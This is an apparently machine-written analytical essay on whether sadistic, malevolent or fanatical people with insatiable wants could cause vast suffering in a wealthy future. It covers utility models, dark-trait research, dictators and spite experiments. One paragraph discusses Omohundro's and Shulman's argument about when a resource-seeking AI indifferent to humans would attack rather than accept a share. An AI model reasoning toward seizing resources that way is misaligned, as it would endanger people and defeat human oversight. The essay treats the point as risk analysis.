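# Malevolent, Sadistic and Fanatical Actors with Unbounded Demand for Resources

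## Why the people who want the most resources matter

Malevolent, sadistic and fanatical actors with unbounded demand for resources are people or groups who want to hurt others or force a creed on them, and who would want more resources no matter how much they had. Researchers who study the long-term future consider them a possible source of suffering on a very large scale. The concern is about a future in which technology has made most people rich by any present standard. When most people have enough, it matters who wants the remaining resources and what they want them for.

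The surplus that remains once people have met their ordinary wants, for themselves and for those close to them, could be very large. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that once AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today (*Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought, 2025). They count other star systems and, eventually, other galaxies among the available resources. A house, good food, medical care and a secure old age would cost next to nothing compared with that wealth.

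A preference is satiable if the satisfaction from each additional unit of resources shrinks towards zero as resources grow. Most wants for personal comfort seem satiable, since a fortieth bathroom adds much less comfort than a second. Demand is unbounded if each additional unit satisfies it about as much as the last, so that no amount is enough. A donor who can save a life for a fixed price, and who cares about each life equally, has an unbounded demand for money because the ten-thousandth life counts for as much as the first.

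### The satiation argument

Suppose a person has a budget W and divides it between personal consumption, c, and resources, r, that go to some unbounded aim. Consumption gives the person A·ln(c), where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The aim gives b·r. The numbers A and b measure how much the person cares about each:

U(c, r) = A·ln(c) + b·r, with c + r = W

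An extra unit of consumption adds A/c to the person's utility, an amount that falls as c rises. An extra unit spent on the aim always adds b. The person therefore spends only on consumption until c reaches A/b, where the two amounts are equal, and spends the rest on the aim. Out of a budget of W, the aim receives W − A/b, which is a share of 1 − (A/b)/W.

One unit is a typical yearly income today. The table compares a person whose A/b is 10 with someone who cares a thousand times less about the aim, and whose A/b is therefore 10,000.

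| Budget W | Aim's share if A/b = 10 | Aim's share if A/b = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.999999% | 99.999% |

A person with a weaker interest in an aim needs a larger budget before it takes up most of their spending. With a budget of a million incomes, even the person with the much weaker interest spends 99% of it on the aim. With a budget of 5, shown in the top row, neither person spends anything on the aim, so an observer could not tell either of them from somebody who didn't have it. Present spending is therefore a poor guide to what people would do with extreme wealth, whether their aims are good or bad.

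The logarithm is only a convenience. A note in *Convergence and Compromise* gives the more general form U(x, y) = f(x) + y, which economists call quasilinear, where f(x) is any function of self-interested goods that rises ever more slowly and y stands for altruistic goods. As long as the slope of f eventually drops below the constant marginal value of y, a person stops increasing their consumption at some point. The value of the aim doesn't need to be linear in resources either. If it yields B·√r, its returns diminish, but more slowly than those of consumption. With 2A/B set at 10, a person with a million units still spends about 99% on the aim.

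The result fails if returns to the aim diminish as fast as returns to consumption. A person whose utility is A·ln(c) + B·ln(r), where c is spending on consumption and r is spending on the aim, spends the fraction B/(A + B) of any budget on the aim. The result therefore depends on whether people have some want whose returns diminish more slowly than the rest.

### What the surplus might go to

The formula is the same whatever the aim is. The r could stand for malaria nets, rare coins, statues of oneself, other people's pain or the triumph of a single faith.

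Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an argument that seems to favour optimism. Most people have some wish to do good. If their selfish wants are fully met before their altruistic ones, then very rich people should end up spending almost everything on others, even if they care about others only a little. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that, provided somebody deliberately decides how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to whichever preferences have the slowest-diminishing returns, but they warn that those preferences "may not be altruistic at all".

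Their examples are mostly odd and harmless. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies or want more and more shrines to their own image. The desire to have more than others looks especially hard to satisfy, since someone who wants to own more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival will need another whenever the rival builds one. People may also have ideological aims whose returns diminish slowly or not at all, and have no interest in finding out whether those aims are good.

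There is limited evidence on what the rich do with their money now. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away perhaps $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Among people in general, the share of income that goes to charity hardly rises with wealth, and within rich countries it may even fall. This is closer to the fixed-fraction case than to the table above. But billionaires probably reinvest most of their returns, and a notes section in *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. Reinvested money has not yet gone to any final use, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to where it will end up. The essay itself treats the comparison as weak evidence.

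Alternatively, selfish consumers may never run out of things to buy, because new technology brings new luxuries. In the formula, this means that A/b rises along with W. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus, who writes on risks from malevolent and fanatical people, discusses a version of this view from Matthew Barnett and finds it plausible. Barnett argues that future technology will mainly serve ordinary economic consumption. If he is right, the surplus is smaller than the satiation argument implies, for both saints and sadists. But his view would remove the concern about a few people with different wants only if it held for nearly everyone, not just the typical consumer.

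Moral aims generally require more resources than selfish ones, because a person has one body, limited hours and a small circle of friends, whereas there is nearly always another stranger to help. Scope-sensitive altruism, meaning concern for others that treats helping twice as many people as about twice as good, has no natural stopping point. Unfortunately, the same is true of moral hatred. A retributivist, who holds that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself, may always find another wrongdoer, and someone spreading a religion by force may always find another unbeliever. So some of the most dangerous people are likely to want surplus resources for the same reason altruists are.

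### Why unbounded wants change what people do

How much an actor wants can also affect whether it chooses to fight. Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) asked when such a system would choose to fight humans if it was indifferent to them and might or might not be able to defeat them. The answer depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the expected value of attacking, including the chance that the attack fails. Shulman proposed that one way to lower the risk is to build systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources.

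A hypothetical actor can accept a secure offer of 1% of all resources or attack to try to win everything, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. If its demand is linear, winning everything is worth 100 times the offer, so attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success exceeds 1%. If the 1% already gives it 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, attacking is better only when the chance of success exceeds 99%. The same reasoning applies to people as well as machines. A dictator with modest wants has little reason to risk a comfortable life on a war of conquest, while one with unbounded wants may accept very long odds.

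Unbounded wants also matter in peaceful exchange, because people who have far more than they need will sell some of it for little in return. The satiation argument does not show this by itself, since it describes a single budget. With logarithmic preferences, a person who owns a million units and gives up a thousand loses about 0.001·A in satisfaction, while a person who owns only 2,000 and gives up the same amount loses about 0.69·A, nearly 700 times as much. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who intensely wants to own every known Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector controls a tiny part of the world's wealth but could still end up with most of the coins, because most owners would rather have the money.

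A majority with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way and let a minority of utilitarians, who want to create as much wellbeing as possible, have all the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wants. This looks like a good arrangement when the minority is utilitarian, but any minority that wanted galaxies and had something to offer for them could make the same deal. How much each group started with would depend on the ownership rules.

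Moorhouse and MacAskill make what they call a rough guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists make up something like 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. So if one person in a hundred has such altruistic preferences, about nine in ten of the people with linear preferences want something else. The guess is not based on data, and it does not distinguish people who want to build shrines from people who want to torture, but it suggests that altruists should not expect to be the only ones bidding for the surplus.

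Differences in values between bidders need not matter much if the values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can nearly satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. It is much harder to think of a shared project for someone who wants people to suffer and someone who wants them not to.

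### The actors and the harm

Malevolent actors have markedly raised "dark traits", which *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes as a group of personality traits made up of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Sadistic actors take pleasure in another's suffering, so they may want it for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) defines ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and will use any means against the evil camp.

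These groups overlap, since sadism is a dark trait and a fanatic may have dark traits too. But their differences affect how they would use a galaxy. A narcissist who isn't sadistic, for example, might fill it with monuments, which would be wasteful but not obviously horrific.

The worst possibility is called an s-risk, short for suffering risk, which is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Writers on the subject usually sort s-risks by the source of the suffering. Incidental harm is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Factory farming is the standard present-day example, because the people who buy the meat would mostly prefer that the animals had not suffered. Natural harm is harm that nobody causes, as when disease or predators kill wild animals. Agential harm is intentional, either as an end in itself or to carry out a threat.

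Most suffering today is unintended. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this will plausibly change, because as a civilisation gains control over its surroundings, its condition depends less on accident and nature and more on what powerful people want. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have dropped dramatically since 1800, largely because of better technology. In the discussion under *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus adds that a selfish person whose methods happen to cause suffering may accept payment to use slightly less efficient ones, but a person who values the suffering itself will be much harder to pay off, because it is part of what that person is trying to buy.

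Abundance may also change what people disagree about. Althaus suggests elsewhere that when nobody needs a job and goods are plentiful, disputes about how to create jobs or lower prices should matter less, and differences over ultimate values should matter more. Fanatics are the least willing to compromise on those values.

The decline of disease makes the argument that intended harm will become the main kind of harm look stronger than it is. Technology has reduced natural harm, but it has sometimes multiplied incidental harm. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. A commenter made a similar objection to Althaus and suggested that the most effective way to make AI systems obedient might involve painful stimuli. Althaus agreed that technological progress gives no strong reason to expect better morals, but still gave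 priority to agential harm, arguing that people who aim at suffering would arrange matter to contain more of it. That seems a fair reason to think such people would do more damage per unit of resources, but it does not establish that they would do more in total, which also depends on how many resources they have.

### What would have to be true

For cruel or coercive actors to be a serious danger in an age of plenty, several things must hold together:

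1. Some people must have cruel or coercive wants that are actually unbounded. A bully who is content to dominate one household does terrible harm there, but has no use for a second planet.
2. The wants must survive great wealth, personal safety and time to reflect, any of which might weaken them.
3. People with such wants must come to control resources, either by winning contests for them or because ownership rules give them a share.
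4. Their share must be able to produce enough suffering to matter beside what the benign majority does with the rest. The benign majority here means everyone whose use of resources is neither cruel nor aimed at imposing an ideology by force.
5. Outsiders must be unable, or unwilling, to protect the victims inside those holdings.

The scenario needs all five conditions to hold, which can make it quite improbable. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. With a 10% chance each, the probability would be 1 in 100,000. But the conditions are probably not independent. Absolute certainty might keep fanatics from revising their aims on reflection and also make them more willing to fight for resources. An owner strong enough to take a distant star system by force may well be strong enough to keep inspectors out of it.

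## Dark personality traits and what leaders who had them did

Some people enjoy hurting others, and many more don't much mind doing it. Psychologists have given questionnaires about these tendencies to hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and biographers have described them in several of the worst dictators of the twentieth century. It is less clear whether anyone's appetite for cruelty keeps growing as their resources grow, because most of the volunteers have modest resources and the dictators, who controlled whole countries, never answered the questionnaires.

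### The four dark traits

Most of the research concerns the four dark traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a cynical and manipulative way of dealing with people, in pursuit of power, money or some other advantage.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, along with a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy is a mixture of callousness, lack of guilt, and impulsive or antisocial behaviour.
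- Sadism includes enjoying suffering that one only watches, as well as suffering that one causes.

Many studies leave out sadism and call the remaining traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) the dark triad. Nearly everyone has at least one dark trait to a small degree. Althaus and Baumann note that plenty of people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's harmless mishap, but very few would kill old friends to secure their own power. Who counts as a "psychopath" or "narcissist" therefore depends on where a researcher sets the cutoff.

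### The dark factor

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. Scores on different intelligence tests are correlated in the same way, which led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence. In 2018 Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that dark traits also have a common core, which they named the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They defined it as a general tendency to pursue one's own ends while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. For instance, someone might believe they are entitled to more than other people, or that stupid people deserve to be cheated.

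The original measure used 93 statements from existing questionnaires, many of which turned out to be poor indicators of D. To find a better set, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, collected 184 statements about twelve traits, including the whole tetrad, spitefulness, egoism and greed. More than 150,000 visitors to a website rated random selections of these from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers dropped statements that had little to do with the rest, then used a search algorithm to find smaller sets that measured the common core almost as well. The resulting questionnaires have 70, 35 and 16 statements. About half the statements in each express decent attitudes, so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a high score. People rate, for example, how hard they find it to watch someone suffer, and whether it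 is wise to collect information to use against others later.

The statistical model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

x = λ·D + γ·S + e

Here D is the person's level on the general factor, S is their level on the part of one trait, such as sadism, that D doesn't account for, and e covers everything else, including careless answers. The numbers λ and γ, called loadings, differ from statement to statement. Researchers estimate them by finding the values that best reproduce the observed correlations between statements. If x, D and S each have a variance of 1, and D and S are uncorrelated, then D accounts for a share λ² of the variation in answers to a statement, and S for a share γ².

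D's share of the common variance is the sum of λ² over all the statements, divided by the sum of λ² + γ² over the same statements. For a statement with λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, D accounts for 0.36/0.45, or 80%, of the variance it shares with other statements, but only 36% of the total variance in the answers to it.

D accounted for 85% of the common variance among the 70 statements. The researchers kept the statements that tracked D best, which makes it look more dominant, as the paper acknowledges. D scores also correlated so highly with seeing the world as a ruthless competition (about 0.9) that the questionnaire may measure a bleak view of other people about as much as a wish to harm them.

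Once the model had accounted for D, the 70 statements captured nothing distinctive about six of the twelve traits, including psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Sadism and greed each kept some variation of their own, so a high D score doesn't show whether a person enjoys others' suffering or always wants more of something. A person with a high score might barely notice the harm they do, notice it and not care, or want it for its own sake. Only in the last case does the person have a reason to spend surplus resources on causing harm.

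Of the traits these questionnaires measure, greed is perhaps the closest to unbounded demand, since Moshagen and colleagues define it partly as an "insatiable desire to acquire more". But saying in an online questionnaire that one always wants more is weak evidence of what one would do with a galaxy's resources.

### How common high scores are

In *What is malevolence*, Althaus and two co-authors looked at the answers of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries to the 16-statement questionnaire. These are the raw percentages for the statements closest to cruelty and callousness, in paraphrase:

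| Attitude | Mild endorsement | Strong endorsement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Would take one punch so that a disliked person got two | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Would not feel very uncomfortable hurting people | 8.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| Does not find it hard to see someone suffer | 7.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% |

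Nearly 17% agreed with the statement about hell, which is startling. The essay allows that perhaps 4% of respondents were insincere, but argues that people have more reason to hide such a wish than to invent it. That may be right, but somebody thinking only of an abusive ex-husband or a murderous dictator could also agree that they would like to make "some people" suffer. Agreement can reflect hatred or a desire for revenge as well as sadism, and it doesn't imply a wish for more victims once the hated person has suffered.

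Consistently dark answers are rarer. More than two million people have taken a D questionnaire on the researchers' website. Someone who chose the mildly dark answer to every statement would average 4 out of 5, and only about 3% of visitors score at least that high. Visitors to a website about dark personality are not a random sample of humanity, and it is hard to tell whether this makes the figure too high or too low.

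Other estimates of sadism are similar. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, gives about 7% for mild, everyday sadism in samples of students, and 2–5% for people who get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. Estimates for the clinical categories depend heavily on definitions. A meta-analysis of 16 samples put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults (confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%), but at only 1.2% when measured with the best-known clinical checklist, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. In a survey of 43,093 Americans, 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if at least one of their symptoms had to interfere with their life or work. The figure fell to 1.0% when researchers counted only symptoms that caused distress or difficulty.

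Still, if only one person in a thousand had strong sadistic wishes, that would be about eight million people. The number whose wishes are also unbounded could be far smaller, and no questionnaire has measured it.

### Stability and heritability

D scores barely change over a month. When 77 people took the 70-statement questionnaire again about 34 days later, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. In earlier research by the same team, people's rankings relative to one another also stayed largely the same over four years. There is no established treatment for dark traits as a whole.

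Personality can still change over a lifetime. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared the "Big Five", which are broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, with more than 20 other features of people's lives, and found that the public underestimates how much personality changes. The study did not cover dark traits, but it is a reason for caution about using a score at age 25 to predict what someone will be like for the rest of their life, especially if lives become very long.

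Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings. If the identical twins are much more alike in a trait, genes probably account for a good part of it. *Narcissism Runs in Families Due to Genetics* (2026) applied an extended version of this method to twins and their families. According to ScienceAlert's *Large twin study reveals a surprise about narcissism*, genes accounted for about half of the differences in narcissism, and experiences that twins did not share accounted for the rest. The researchers found no sign that growing up in the same home made a difference. An older study of 1,912 adolescent Swedish twins, summarised by NEJM Clinician, estimated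 heritabilities of 33–53% for three dimensions of psychopathy.

The half that researchers attribute to unshared experience also includes measurement error, so it overstates the effect of particular life events. None of these results suggests that better homes alone would remove dark traits from the population.

### Why the most dangerous people may pass the test

People have little to gain from lying on an anonymous questionnaire, but a candidate for high office has a strong incentive to give answers that make them seem kind. Althaus and Baumann argue that the worst people to test this way are clever, charming and self-controlled, and will recognise the importance of not getting caught. Many dictators presented themselves, often successfully, as selfless servants of a cause.

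Clinical research has a related problem, because therapists and prisons see people whose traits have got them into trouble. The usual psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and lack of realistic goals. Somebody who is cruel and manipulative but also patient may never see a therapist or a judge, and Althaus and Baumann consider such a person more dangerous than one who scores high on everything. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, finds that coldness, lack of remorse and grandiosity predict sadism better than other psychopathic traits do, so the traits that go with sadism are not the ones that tend to get people imprisoned.

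People with dark traits seem to have some insight into those traits. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote a classic description of psychopathy, thought that psychopaths could not see themselves as others did, but more recent studies contradict this. Such insight makes anonymous self-reports more useful for research, but it doesn't help much with screening, because people who know they have these traits can try to hide them.

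One alternative is to ask people who know the person. *A Concise Informant-Rated Measure of the Dark Triad* tested a short questionnaire of this kind in two studies, the larger with 395 pairs, and found strong agreement between people's own answers and their informants'. This makes it more plausible that both sets of answers measure something real. But informants are most useful when their answers differ from the person's own, and volunteers in a low-stakes study have little reason to deceive anyone.

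Researchers also lack standard questionnaires for informants. *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* (2026) describes most earlier ones as improvised versions of self-report questionnaires, with little evidence of their validity, and sets out to develop proper versions. Even better questionnaires may give misleading results if a skilled manipulator has charmed or pressured the informants.

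Background checks could help more, because it is harder to hide 20 years of betraying people than to fake answers for an afternoon. Investigators already interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, and review medical records, for top-secret security clearances. Brain scans might one day reveal whether someone feels pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of pain. But scientists would have to calibrate such a test on known sadists, who are mostly the ones who failed to hide their sadism.

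When dangerous traits are rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 3% of candidates for some post have such traits, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, the test would flag 27 dangerous people and 97 harmless ones, so nearly four in five of those flagged would be harmless. Governments could also abuse any trusted test by declaring their opponents to be psychopaths. These are good reasons to treat a test result as one piece of evidence about a person, and to give more weight to what they have done.

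### The case of Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann write that Hitler, Stalin and Mao presided over several of the greatest atrocities ever committed and appear to have had highly elevated dark traits. Such people might again gain control of a major country, this time with much more powerful technology. Althaus and Baumann think the leaders' personalities helped to cause the harm, but don't claim that personality was the main cause.

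The evidence comes from biographies and historical studies. Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades, gave detailed instructions for torture and had victims' loved ones watch. Mao also gave instructions for violence, and reportedly took pleasure in watching torture. After the failed attempt to assassinate Hitler in 1944, the regime hanged plotters with piano wire on Hitler's instructions and filmed their deaths. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

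This evidence is of mixed quality. Historians don't seriously dispute that Stalin had old comrades killed, but claims about what a dictator enjoyed are much harder to check. Speer had strong reasons to distance himself from Hitler after the war, and historians have caught him in other self-serving falsehoods. The claim about Mao's pleasure comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's *Mao: The Unknown Story*, and many specialists on China have criticised that book's use of sources. *A Brotherhood of Tyrants*, by Hershman and Lieb, which is cited on Stalin, attributes tyranny to manic depression. Glad, also cited, favours malignant narcissism, a proposed combination of narcissism, antisocial behaviour, paranoia and a sadism that the person accepts as part of who they are. Because these writers diagnose similar conduct differently, none of their diagnoses deserves much trust.

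Diagnosis at a distance has a poor reputation. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined. Historians can't examine Stalin, but they can reasonably draw some conclusions about his character from decades of documented behaviour. The documents support the claim that he was ruthless and vindictive far better than they support a score on a scale of sadism.

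Hindsight is a more serious problem. Biographers look for cruelty in men who did enormous harm, and they may overlook similar behaviour in leaders who did good. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this. They contrast the three dictators with autocrats who seem to have been kinder, such as Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev, but those names also come to mind because of how they ruled, so the comparison has the same flaw. In a fairer test, raters would judge leaders only on anonymised material from before they took power, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predicted how those leaders ruled.

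Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Harry Truman thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann take such misjudgements as evidence that people are bad at detecting malevolence. They acknowledge that some of the statements of trust may have been mere diplomacy. The signs of malevolence may also have been fainter at the time than they appear in a biography written after the atrocities.

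The evidence also lacks a count of all the leaders who had dark traits. If 3% of national leaders had highly elevated dark traits, that would be 30 in every 1,000, and most of them would not have ruled over anything like the Holocaust. To judge how dangerous the traits are, we would need to know how those others behaved. Althaus and Baumann list more dictators who they think had dark traits, including Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and Nicolae Ceaușescu, but a list of bad dictators doesn't show how other leaders with these traits behaved.

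### How much the leader matters

Perhaps the same atrocities would have happened under other leaders. Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individual leaders, and that political instability helps to bring dictators to power. Power may also make people crueller. Much of the evidence of personal sadism dates from after these leaders had gained nearly absolute power, so it can't show what they were like before.

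Some behaviour that looks like malice also has a strategic explanation. Dictators at risk of being overthrown often purge officers and split their security forces so that no single group can seize power. A calculating ruler who was not sadistic might have killed some of the same rivals. But the fear of a coup explains much less of the violence against peasants, prisoners and minorities, who could not have staged one.

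In one of their better arguments for the importance of personality, Althaus and Baumann compare leaders who had the same ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin but did far less harm. The comparison is imperfect, since they ruled a more settled country than he did. Khrushchev, who later released prisoners, had also helped to carry out deadly purges in Moscow and Ukraine under Stalin. This suggests that a subordinate's situation can override much of their personality, and that the character of the person at the top may matter all the more.

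*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) is a statistical study of leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to economic conditions, so a systematic shift in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. The study found such shifts, mainly in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints. This is good evidence that individual leaders matter, but the study measured economic growth rather than mass killing, and a leader can affect growth through competence or beliefs as well as character.

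The evidence on personality itself is weaker. Gallagher and Allen (2014) found that US presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force. This is what one would expect, but there have been fewer than 50 presidents, and they faced very different crises. Being less altruistic than other presidents is also very different from wanting people to suffer.

Alessandro Nai and colleagues have asked experts to rate politicians in many countries. Nai and Toros (2020) found that politicians with autocratic tendencies scored higher on the dark triad than politicians in general, and Nai (2019) found that candidates with darker ratings ran more negative campaigns and made more use of fear. But the experts had seen how these politicians behaved. If an expert rates a politician as callous because he attacks the courts and insults his opponents, the rating can't also explain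 why he does so. The experts' own politics may affect their ratings too.

Self-reports avoid that circularity. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments six statements measuring D. *What is malevolence* reports that the candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher, on a five-point scale, than German students in other researchers' studies. The gap is large, but the candidates also differed from the students in age and career, and politicians who answer a researcher's questions may not be typical. The comparison also doesn't show whether dark traits help people win power.

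How much a dark leader matters may depend on institutions. If a ruthless prime minister wanted a rival shot, the police would usually refuse and the attempt would end the prime minister's career. In a lawless state, the same person might have the rival shot soon after taking power. Althaus and Baumann say they are only somewhat confident about how malevolent leaders affect broader risks such as war and totalitarian rule, because the evidence is "fairly weak". For autocracies, though, it seems more likely than not that a great many people died because Stalin was in charge rather than a milder communist.

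### What these leaders wanted more of

A leader can cause millions of deaths without wanting them. Most of the victims of Mao's Great Leap Forward starved, as officials took grain from the countryside to meet impossible targets. Mao's part in this is strong evidence of callousness, and possibly of a need to be right, but it doesn't show that he wanted the peasants to suffer. If resources were abundant, a merely callous ruler could feed everyone while giving up almost nothing, and might do so just to avoid trouble.

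Power, glory and victims are three different things to want, although a dictator may pursue them all at once.

The appetite for power looks very hard to satisfy. *What is malevolence* cites a study in which all of the tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, correlate with a stronger motivation to gain power. Power is also relative, so a ruler who has crushed one rival may worry about the next, and a paranoid one can find enemies among his closest allies, as Stalin did. But much of this appetite is a wish to be safe, and a ruler who was truly secure might stop. Stalin avoided open war with the United States after 1945, so he was evidently not willing to risk everything for more territory. Hitler was much more willing to gamble.

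The desire for glory may be the clearest example of a desire without a limit. Hitler, Stalin and Mao, like most dictators, put enormous resources into cults of personality, which kept growing long after everyone in the country knew the leader's face. Vanity doesn't explain all of this spending, since a cult also makes potential rivals display their loyalty in public. But narcissists typically strive for uniqueness and supremacy, and it is always possible to have more admirers, or a bigger monument than the last great conqueror. Fortunately, admirers don't have to suffer, so the main danger would be what the ruler did to people who declined to admire him.

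The biographical record suggests a more limited demand for victims than the death tolls do. If Speer's story is true, Hitler watched the same film again and again, which required no new victims. Sadistic pleasure of that kind takes time and attention. Somebody who watched torture for ten hours a day for 80 years would spend about 292,000 hours on it, so even with a new victim every hour, the total would be under 300,000. That is a monstrous number, but far fewer people than died under any of these three dictators, and tiny compared with what a star system could hold. A longer life would raise the total, but not the number of victims the sadist could watch at once.

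Hatred doesn't have this limit, because a person who hates a group can want its members to suffer or die without being there to see it. The Nazi regime kept murdering Jews while it was losing the war and badly needed labour, so killing them was an end in itself. But the regime wanted to eliminate a particular people, and that kind of aim ends when none of them are left, unless the killers name a new enemy, as they often do.

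Cruel leaders could also have scruples. Hitler reportedly gave up meat for moral reasons, and described the slaughter of animals at dinner to put his colleagues off eating meat. Stalin risked prison and death for communism before he had any power. Both men wanted particular people to suffer, for reasons they probably believed in, and did not simply want as much suffering as possible.

None of this rules out someone who wants as much suffering as possible. Experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether the other person is really in pain, not just whether they convincingly appear to be. If so, some might value pain that they only know about, and the number of victims they could want would not be limited by how many they could watch. *What is malevolence* lists as an open question whether powerful sadists would want to create suffering that they could not observe.

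## What experiments show about spite and sadism

People can agree with a cruel statement in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Researchers have also run experiments in which people can make a stranger worse off, often by giving up some of their own money or effort. Economists have mostly used these experiments to study spite, the willingness to accept a loss to make someone else worse off. Psychologists have looked for sadism by giving people the chance to kill insects or blast a stranger with noise, and asking how much they enjoyed it.

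### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, let people in groups of four "burn" one another's money. The 116 participants, mostly students, first built up money by betting. Two people in each group, picked by alphabetical order of surname, openly received extra money. When the burning began, these two had about £11 each on average, and the other two had about £6. Destroying £1 of someone else's money cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending on the session. Nobody could gain money by burning, and people chose anonymously and only once.

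Even so, 62.5% of participants burned someone else's money, and the average participant lost nearly half of what they had. The researchers had expected a price of 25p to stop most of the burning, but it didn't. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result, since the share who burned money was almost the same among participants who clearly understood the instructions.

The unequal gifts make the motive hard to identify, because people may have burned money that they thought others didn't deserve. *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) describes a game without this problem. Forty students at Tilburg University were paid to rate magazine advertisements, in anonymous pairs with the same expected earnings. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money, free of charge. In one version the partner could see how much the student had destroyed,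 and students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions. In the other version a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student had destroyed anything, and students did so in 39.4% of decisions.

*The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) used an even simpler game, in which two people with equal sums decided once, at the same time, whether to pay to reduce the other's money. Destroying money cost a fifth of the amount destroyed. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these games, reports that 25.8% of people destroyed money when the other person might have lost it by chance anyway, and 10% when that could not happen. Evidently some people refrain from petty cruelty because of how it would look to others or to themselves.

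The broadest evidence comes from *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), which pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed someone's money in about 30% of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum. But the rate ranged from 14% in group projects with rounds of punishment and counter-punishment to 60% in "vendetta" games, in which two people take turns stealing from each other at a cost. Because the rate varies so much between games, the 30% average probably reflects which games economists have run more than how destructive people are in general.

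Journals don't seem to have favoured findings of destruction, since published studies found slightly less of it than unpublished ones. Online and field experiments found at least as much destruction as laboratory ones, so the behaviour is not limited to students in laboratories.

### Getting ahead, getting even and enjoying harm

A person who destroys a stranger's money may want to get ahead of them, get even with them or enjoy hurting them. Jeon and Mago set out a formula that includes all of these motives. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

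U = m + g(m, n) + r·d + α·d + β·D

Here m is the person's own money after paying for any destruction, n is the other person's money, D is the amount destroyed, and d is 1 if the person destroys anything and 0 if not. The term g covers feelings about who has more, and r is the wish to retaliate for unkindness, whether actual or expected. The last two terms represent pleasure in harm. The person gets α from destroying anything, however little, and β from each unit of damage. Experimenters see only how much the person destroyed, so they usually change the game until most of the motives no longer apply.

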